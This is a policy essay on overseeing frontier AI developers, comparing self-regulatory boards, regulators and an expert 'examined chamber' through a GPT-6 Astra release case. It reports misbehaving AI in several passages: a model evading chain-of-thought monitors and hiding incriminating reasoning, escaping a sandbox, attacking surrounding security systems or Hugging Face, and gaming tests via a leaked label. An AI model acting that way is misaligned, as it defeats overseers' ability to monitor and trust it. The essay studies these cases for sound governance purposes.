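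On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body on the same model. Developers would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deployment in the United States. Bloomberg then reported that Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a FINRA-style regulator that would report to the SEC. The idea may still have support in the government. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton, a former SEC chairman, may let the industry set up such a body.

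Thomas gives the most detailed design, published in Lawfare, an online law and security journal. Every developer above a computing threshold would have to join the body. Technical staff would draft the rules, a board would approve them, and a government supervisor built from CAISI would also have to approve them before they took effect. Models, including those a company uses only internally, would have to pass safety tests. A company could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court.

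The member companies would elect the industry's governors, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. FINRA, by comparison, has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Only the board could remove a governor, and terms would be staggered and longer than four years. Thomas thinks this is the best protection available now that *Trump v. Slaughter* lets presidents dismiss most regulators. The president couldn't fire the board but would still have a lot of influence over it, because he would control the supervisor, which could veto new governors and would have to approve the budget.

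The rule for choosing independent governors seems more doubtful. A new one would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. Thomas wants governors whom both sides respect, but the rule lets the industry decide who counts as independent. The industry would also have a reason to reject candidates, because it could gain control of the board as independents retired. If a board had 12 independents and 10 industry governors, three unfilled retirements among the independents would give the industry a majority of ten to nine. Keeping governors in office until they are replaced would prevent this, but it would also let the industry keep a friendly governor indefinitely.

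Nguyen and colleagues describe a slower version of the same problem, which they call "composition drift" at FINRA. The concern is that public governors hold the majority, but their conflicts of interest can gradually move the board away from the public's priorities. A count of independent seats would not reveal this. Nguyen and colleagues also want to reserve seats for allies and public interest groups, and they warn that foreign governments will hesitate to let an American, industry-funded body judge what is safe.

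### Industry money and industry rules

Credit-rating agencies are the standard example of the risks of industry funding. Companies paid the agencies to rate the bonds they sold, and the agencies gave high ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen and colleagues call this the closest analogy to AI developers paying their own evaluators.

The warning applies more to some plans than to others. A bond issuer that expected a poor rating could go to another agency, and developers could switch bodies in much the same way under the accord and the FRONTIER Act. No single company could do this under Thomas's plan, because there would be only one body. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund it, within limits set by law, and those companies would pass the cost on to all their customers. Thomas says this dilutes the influence of any single developer,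 but it does so only partly, because frontier developers buy an enormous amount of computing power and Google is both a developer and a seller.

ARI proposes passing inspection fees through a fund that the regulator controls, rotating the verifiers, and capping the share of revenue that a verifier may get from any one developer. The cap would be hard to apply because the plan covers only a handful of companies. At 20 percent, for example, every verifier would need at least five developers as clients. ARI accepts that the cap has to fit the size of the market, so the cap might have to be high at first.

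Nguyen and colleagues propose separating funding by purpose. Only neutral funding would pay for defining what "safe" means, while industry could fund shared testing equipment. Organisations with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. Each company would have to commit funding and access to its models together for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This looks like the best of the remedies for the funding problem, if neutral funding can be found. Congress is an obvious source, but it could cut the funding as easily as a company could.

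Letting developers write their own rules is a separate danger, which would remain even with full public funding. Thomas defends industry drafting because insiders know the technology and can write rules faster than an agency. He admits they would prefer to write one set of rules and stop. The supervisor could therefore request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas also expects companies to favour enforcement against each other, because every rule costs some of them more than others.

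That should work for rules that hurt one company more than its rivals, but not where all the members want the same thing, such as a weak rule on using AI to automate their own research, or a threshold that burdens newcomers. Thomas anticipates the threshold problem and gives the supervisor control of the threshold. For the rule on automating research, only the supervisor's threat remains, and it is credible only if the supervisor has enough expertise to write a decent rule alone. But the main reason for having the private body is that the government is short of expertise.

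ARI favors a smaller role for companies, which would contribute evidence and ideas while the regulator writes the standards. This is slower and requires more of the government's staff, but it seems safer for rules on whether a company may release a model. Industry drafting is easier to accept for technical details such as the format of a test report.

### Selection by lot, and a trust inside a company

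Students have written a constitution for an AI regulator whose members would be chosen by lot, rather than by a government or an industry. Companies therefore couldn't lobby for friendly appointments. But the members would depend on their technical staff to explain what test results mean, so influence might move to whoever hires the staff.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust consists of people with no financial stake in the company, who have the right to choose a majority of its board of directors. They also choose their own successors, which could make the trust resistant to change. The trust can't write rules for other developers or directly overrule a product decision.

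Critics point out that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the rules of Anthropic's trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defends this as a failsafe for an experimental structure. It may be a reasonable precaution, but it means shareholders could reduce the trustees' powers over their objections, as the House of Commons did to the House of Lords in 1949.

### The bodies compared

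The people who govern these bodies are all appointed, elected, hired or drawn by lot. The closest thing to an examination in the American plans is Thomas's suggestion that each developer's safety officers could need a licence from the self-regulatory body before they sign off on an evaluation. This would give them a professional standing that doesn't depend on their employer. FINRA already requires brokers, but not its own governors, to pass its qualification examinations.

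| Body | Who picks members | Test of expertise | What it can order | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who can overrule | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Commission | Technical record, independence | Nothing; sends alerts | EU budget | Commission | AI Office can decline to act | Provided for in law |
| EU AI Office | Commission | Staff competitions or contract hiring | Documents, tests, restrictions and fines, through the Commission | EU budget | Commission | Court of Justice | Full powers since August |
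| UN panel | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | Review of candidates | Nothing | UN and its donors | Terms end after three years | Governments can ignore it | Exists |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government department | Hiring | Nothing | Taxpayers | Department | Ministers | Exists, without statutory powers |
| CAISI, on which OpenAI would build | Commerce Department | Hiring | Nothing | Taxpayers | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Exists, without regulatory powers |
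| California's verifiers and auditors | State decides who may act | State standards | Nothing; they assess | Presumably the audited company | Presumably the state, by removing them from the register | State agencies, courts | Laws signed |
| White House accord's auditors | Each company | No common test | Nothing; they report to the company's board | Each company | Each company | Each company's board | Companies to hire them by 31 December |
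| Super Intelligence Force | President | None | Nothing by itself | Taxpayers | President | President | Report due around February 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Developer, from a licensed list | Licensing criteria | Nothing; Commerce can suspend a model in an emergency | Developer | Developer can switch; Commerce can revoke a licence | Commerce Department | Bill before the House |
| ARI's regulator | Government | Hiring; accreditation for private verifiers | Standards, penalties, 72-hour halts | Government; developers pay for private inspections | Government | Courts, Congress | Proposal |
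| Thomas's FINRA-style board | Members elect industry governors; both groups approve independents | Judgement and knowledge of AI, no examination | Binding rules, tests, lighter sanctions | Levy on computing providers | Only the board | Supervisor, then courts | Proposal |
| Ball's private overseers | Founders, with a government licence | Licensing | Conditions for certification, for those who opt in | Presumably the developers | Government can revoke a licence | Government | Proposal |

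## Testing an examined chamber on the supervision of AI developers

Supervising AI developers involves several tasks, and an examined chamber would be far better at some than at others. The tasks are deciding how much risk is acceptable, writing standards that put that decision into practice, judging the safety cases that developers submit, allowing or stopping each release, and ordering a halt in an emergency. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

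The table scores how much each task demands, from 1 (very little) to 5 (a great deal). The scores are rough judgements.

| Task | Speed | Technical depth | Secrecy | Value judgement | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide how much risk is acceptable | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Elected house; an examined chamber could revise |
| Write standards | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Regulator; an examined chamber could review |
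| Judge a safety case | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | Regulator |
| Allow or stop a release | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | Regulator, with an appeal to a court |
| Order an emergency halt | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | Regulator, after the developer's own staff |

### Matching tasks to institutions

Experts who agree on every fact can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose they all think that releasing a model now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage. Waiting a month for better safeguards would remove this risk but cost users $200 million. The expected damage is $100 million, so someone who weighs all losses equally would release the model, while someone who counts catastrophic losses three times as heavily would wait. No examination can show which of them is right, so the elected house should decide.

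Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill under which the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable disaster in the near future. The disaster would have to cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. Anthropic would be subject to this law, and voters might want a stricter one. They seem to care about the subject. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in one exit poll after the November 2026 elections, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, so some of this concern is probably about electricity and land, not dangerous models. An examined chamber could propose revisions to the bill on behalf of people who have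 no vote, such as foreigners and future generations.

Standards need more detail and go out of date faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on its latest flagship model, describes three new biology tests whose provisional warning levels rest partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. In one, the model predicts how mutations change the function of a human protein. OpenAI set the warning level at 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect prediction, and Astra scored 0.40. The company admits that such levels are hard to set and expects to change them. Writing 0.60 into a statute would be foolish, but a chamber that reviewed the standards every year or two could ask who the 14 experts were and why OpenAI surveyed so few.

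To judge a safety case, the reviewers need to rerun some of the tests themselves. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions, but also less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. It sometimes evaded those monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. A reviewer has to decide whether the better behaviour makes up for the reduced visibility, and three hundred legislators can't do that in a debate. They also couldn't all have access to unreleased models. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

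Emergencies leave even less time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No legislature meets that quickly. American legislators are trying to react faster. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI caucus that will assess incidents and inform Congress. However, the caucus can't order anyone to stop an activity.

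The US government has shown that an executive can halt a model within hours. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that Anthropic received the export control order against its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026 and announced the same day that it was disabling both for all users. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no detailed reasons and that officials had shown it only a minor problem. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, call this power a "kill switch" and want Congress to hold it to the same standards as the rest of AI regulation. An examined chamber could help afterwards, for example by making ministers justify a halt in a closed session within a few days.

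### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI classifies its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules it wrote itself. A model is at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

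By 1 September OpenAI believed Astra had reached the level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and how it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control.

Even so, OpenAI thought its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests of whether a model could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

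The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning and two days after the firm finding. A limited group of organisations got access first, and paying users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

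**A one-year delaying power.** A chamber with only this power could have done nothing about the release, because it can delay bills but not products. If the elected house had rushed through a ban on 7 August 2026 and the chamber had objected, the ban would have become law 338 days after the rollout. To make the ban law by 7 August despite the chamber's objection, the elected house would have had to pass it a year earlier, about six months before OpenAI released its first model at even the next level down, "High". Members therefore need to know at least a year ahead what kinds of capability are coming, and Astra's test results would have reached them much too late.

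The delay would have been useful if the law already required approval for models like Astra and the government wanted to repeal that requirement. A chamber's power over the release of such models depends on whether the law permits or bans them when the two houses do nothing. A chamber with an absolute veto can keep a model off the market by refusing to vote for it if the law bans such models unless both houses approve them, but the veto has no effect on release if the law already permits them. However, a ban with exceptions would require the legislature to make licensing decisions about individual models.

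Legislators can also pass a law early that takes effect only after a later event. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of an export rule for risky models that would apply only once an automated system could check a model at a cost of at most $10,000, with error rates of no more than 1 percent. Two houses could similarly agree on rules for the first model at the Critical level long before anyone builds it. Somebody must still declare that the event has happened, and LawAI concedes that an administration opposed to regulation could delay that declaration.

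**A committee that can suspend releases.** A standing committee of, say, fifteen members with security clearance and their own engineers would suit the case better. From public information alone, it would have known for 27 days before the release that Astra might be at the Critical level, and for two days that it was. It would have had no time to study the full system card, which OpenAI published on the day of the release. On 1 September the company was still declining to give a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The committee would therefore need a legal right to the test results from 7 August, to advance notice of the release, and to the complete safety case some weeks beforehand.

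Suppose the law gave the committee 30 days. If that period had begun with OpenAI's first warning, the rollout could have started on 6 September, only three days late. But OpenAI was still strengthening its safeguards on 7 August, so the committee would have spent much of that time on an unfinished safety case. If the period had begun on 1 September, when OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient, the rollout could not have started before 1 October.

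The law must also specify what happens if the committee misses its deadline. Beier and MacCarthy suggest that audits should count as approved after a set time, as in American merger reviews. This would prevent the committee from blocking a model through inaction, but a company might then win approval by submitting more documents than the committee could review in time.

Many of the committee's suspensions would look like mistakes. Suppose 5 out of 100 releases are too dangerous, and the committee suspends 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the safe ones. It then stops four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones, so about 70 percent of its suspensions are wrong. That may be acceptable if suspensions last two weeks and occasionally prevent a disaster. But unelected members would have trouble defending it, because the public would notice the delays but not the disasters they prevented.

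In the United States, such a committee would need a constitutional amendment. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that one house of Congress could not overturn an executive decision by itself, because an act with that kind of legal force must pass both houses and go to the president. An amendment that created an examined chamber could allow an exception. The committee's members would then both help write the law and apply it to named companies, so those companies should get a hearing and an appeal.

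A regulator would need the same information as the committee, at the same time, but it could have full-time staff dedicated to the work. The US government had already handled Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6, in roughly this way. OpenAI held back the model's full launch in June at the government's request, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the models while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The administration cleared the launch in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing*. There were no settled rules for this process, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disliked "the government picking the customers". A statute could set such rules without creating a new legislative chamber.

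A competent regulator might well have let Astra go ahead, perhaps with restrictions like those OpenAI chose, but it could have asked for a franker safety case before the release. On 9 September, six days after the rollout began, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures does not show the model to be reliable in every setting.

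None of the three overseers would be much use if it monitored only releases. During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One of the models involved was unreleased, and OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also restarted a large training run on 28 August, six days before Astra's rollout, and a body that controlled only releases would have had no say in that. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI has called for mandatory incident reports and more insight into how companies use models internally, and any of the three overseers would need both.

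### How fast the syllabus ages

A member who began a seven-year term in an examined chamber in autumn 2019 would have left in autumn 2026. At the time of the examination, the best-known language model was GPT-2, whose stories tended to become incoherent within a page or so. In the last weeks of the term, the member might have had to judge Astra.

AI capabilities can change a great deal even within one year. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5 percent. On 3 September, Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's like-for-like measure. A candidate who wrote in an April examination that AI systems couldn't solve such puzzles would have been correct, but that answer would have been badly out of date before the candidate finished the first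 year of training.

If a chamber replaces one seventh of its members every year, the average member took the examination three and a half years ago. Candidates should also have fair warning of changes to the syllabus. With two years' notice, the average member studied a syllabus set five and a half years ago. Three-year terms and one year's notice would cut this to two and a half years, which is still a long time in AI.

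Knowledge of particular tests can go out of date within months. OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in February 2026, and by September it had retired the tests it had used for that level because they had become too easy, so a candidate who had memorised them would have wasted the effort. The system card's puzzles about evidence should stay useful for years. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that the score is too high. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one that it recalled from its training. In a biology test, early versions of a model worked out how many answers were correct because a label in the test environment contained the phrase "single_true".

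Examiners could give candidates such results without the explanation and ask what might be wrong. A candidate who can spot a leaked answer in 2026 can probably still spot one in 2033.

Members could also retake the examination every two years. But if those who fail lose their seats, whoever controls the examination can remove sitting members, and a long single term no longer protects their independence. It would be safer to take members who fail off the AI committee and let them keep their vote in the full chamber.

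Shorter terms for specialists would keep the chamber's knowledge more current, but more people would pass through it. If the chamber had twenty AI specialists, about 67 would leave over ten years on three-year terms, compared with 29 on seven-year terms, and AI developers would be obvious employers for many of them. Specialists on shorter terms would also have less future salary to lose if caught taking a bribe.

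The most practical solution is to hire technical staff, who can join and leave as the field changes. But an elected house can hire the same people, so examined members would have an advantage only if they asked the staff better questions than elected members do. That seems plausible, especially if the exam tested the ability to interpret evidence, but nobody has tried it.

AI systems could do some of the staff's work, and LawAI expects them to take over much of the compliance paperwork. But many of the best systems come from the companies under supervision. Axios reports that OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training. If the chamber used one of those models to check Astra's safety case, it could again miss any flaw it had missed during training.

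### A small pool of experts

An examination works well when many suitable people compete for each seat. Nguyen and colleagues think an AI overseer's scarcest resource will be people who can run scientifically valid tests on frontier models, and they note that this expertise has increasingly moved to private companies.

Suppose a country has 2,000 people who could judge a safety case (the number is a guess). If 1,600 of them work for a frontier developer, recently left one or own shares in one, 400 remain. If one in ten of those applies, the chamber has 40 candidates for 20 specialist seats. The top half score, on average, 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. Given the 2022 estimate that ability tests correlate 0.31 with job performance, their expected performance is only 0.25 standard deviations above the average candidate's. With a hundred candidates for every seat, the figure would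 be 0.83.

The chamber could admit people with industry ties, but some of them would own a lot of shares in AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public by June 2026, according to The Straits Times. If a member holds $5 million of a developer's shares and a vote raises the shares' value by 10 percent, the member gains $500,000 without anyone offering a bribe. Members should therefore have to sell such shares before they take their seats, although shares in a private company can be hard to sell.

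A regulator has to recruit from the same pool, but it can hire an engineer for six months to work on one narrow problem and keep them away from their former employer's models. A legislator barred from every vote affecting a former employer would miss most of the important ones.

Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a profession, with stable careers, strict conflict-of-interest rules and scholarships for people who agree to work in public service. This might produce a reasonable field of candidates for the chamber in ten years, but it would help a regulator just as much.

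### Advantages over a regulator

Members of an examined chamber would not need campaign money, which may soon matter more in AI policy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites Irwin's reporting that AI-related campaign spending in 2028 will far exceed that of the 2026 midterm elections. A regulator's staff don't need campaign money either, but elected politicians set their budget.

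The chamber would also provide continuity. Both houses of Congress changed hands in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their own areas of responsibility. An examined chamber would have kept its members and their experience through the election. But many voters had just said AI influenced their vote, and a chamber with the same members might have ignored what they wanted.

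An examined chamber's most distinctive advantage is its power to block a bad law. This could matter because companies under pressure tend to loosen their rules. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. They may well ask legislators to weaken legal requirements too.

However, a veto protects only laws that already exist. In December 2026 Congress was still arguing about its first comprehensive law on frontier models, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes legislators struggling to keep up with the technology. Another chamber would slow them further. Under the proposed SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18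 months. Hashim considers that a very long wait. A hostile chamber with the power to delay bills for a year could extend it to 30 months.

Creating the chamber would take longer still, because it would require an amendment to the US constitution, which needs the approval of two-thirds of each house of Congress and 38 states. No amendment can take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, so the examined chamber would probably have to be a third house. The country would then have to write the examination, hold it, and train the first members. LawAI argues that governments must start building the capacity to govern the most powerful AI systems before those systems arrive, because building it takes years. That is a reason to begin with an institution that an ordinary law can create.

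The chamber's power would also end at the border. The Chinese company Zhipu offers its GLM-5.2 model as a free download that organisations can run on their own computers, according to Hindustan Times. A British chamber could keep an American model off the British market but couldn't stop a company from training it in California. Regulators have the same problem, though they can exchange test results with foreign counterparts much more easily than a legislature can.

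### When a chamber would do better

A regulator answerable to an elected house is the better choice unless the elected house often passes bad laws. Suppose a fraction *b* of its AI laws are bad, and an examined chamber blocks a fraction *s* of the bad ones and *f* of the good ones. If a bad law does as much harm as a good law does good, the chamber helps when

*bs* > (1 − *b*)*f*.

If an examined chamber blocks 70 percent of bad laws and 30 percent of good ones, more than 30 percent of the elected house's laws must be bad for the chamber to be worth having. If bad laws do twice as much harm as good laws do good, the threshold falls to about 18 percent. If the chamber can only delay laws, its benefits and harms shrink by about the same proportion, so the threshold hardly changes.

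Several other conditions would have to hold as well:

- The country already has reasonable AI laws for the chamber to defend. Where there are none, a veto mostly protects the absence of rules.
- A regulator judges safety cases and orders halts, while the chamber keeps to legislation and review.
- Each specialist seat attracts many qualified candidates without shares in a developer or a job waiting at one.
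- A body outside the chamber updates the syllabus every year or two, and the members have technical staff of their own.
- The leading developers are based in the country, or can't afford to lose its market.
- Voters accept that the chamber may hold up laws they want.

In late 2026, the United States meets the condition about where developers are based but has no comprehensive federal AI law for a chamber to defend. The EU has such a law and a market that developers want access to, though most of them train their models elsewhere. Neither has many independent experts.

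In a country that met all these conditions, the chamber's most useful power might be protecting the regulator. The constitution could require the chamber's consent before a president dismisses the regulator's head or the elected house cuts its budget. Members could decide such questions without rerunning any tests, and an examination syllabus several years old would do little harm. They might still protect a head who deserved dismissal, particularly if many of them hoped to work for the regulator.
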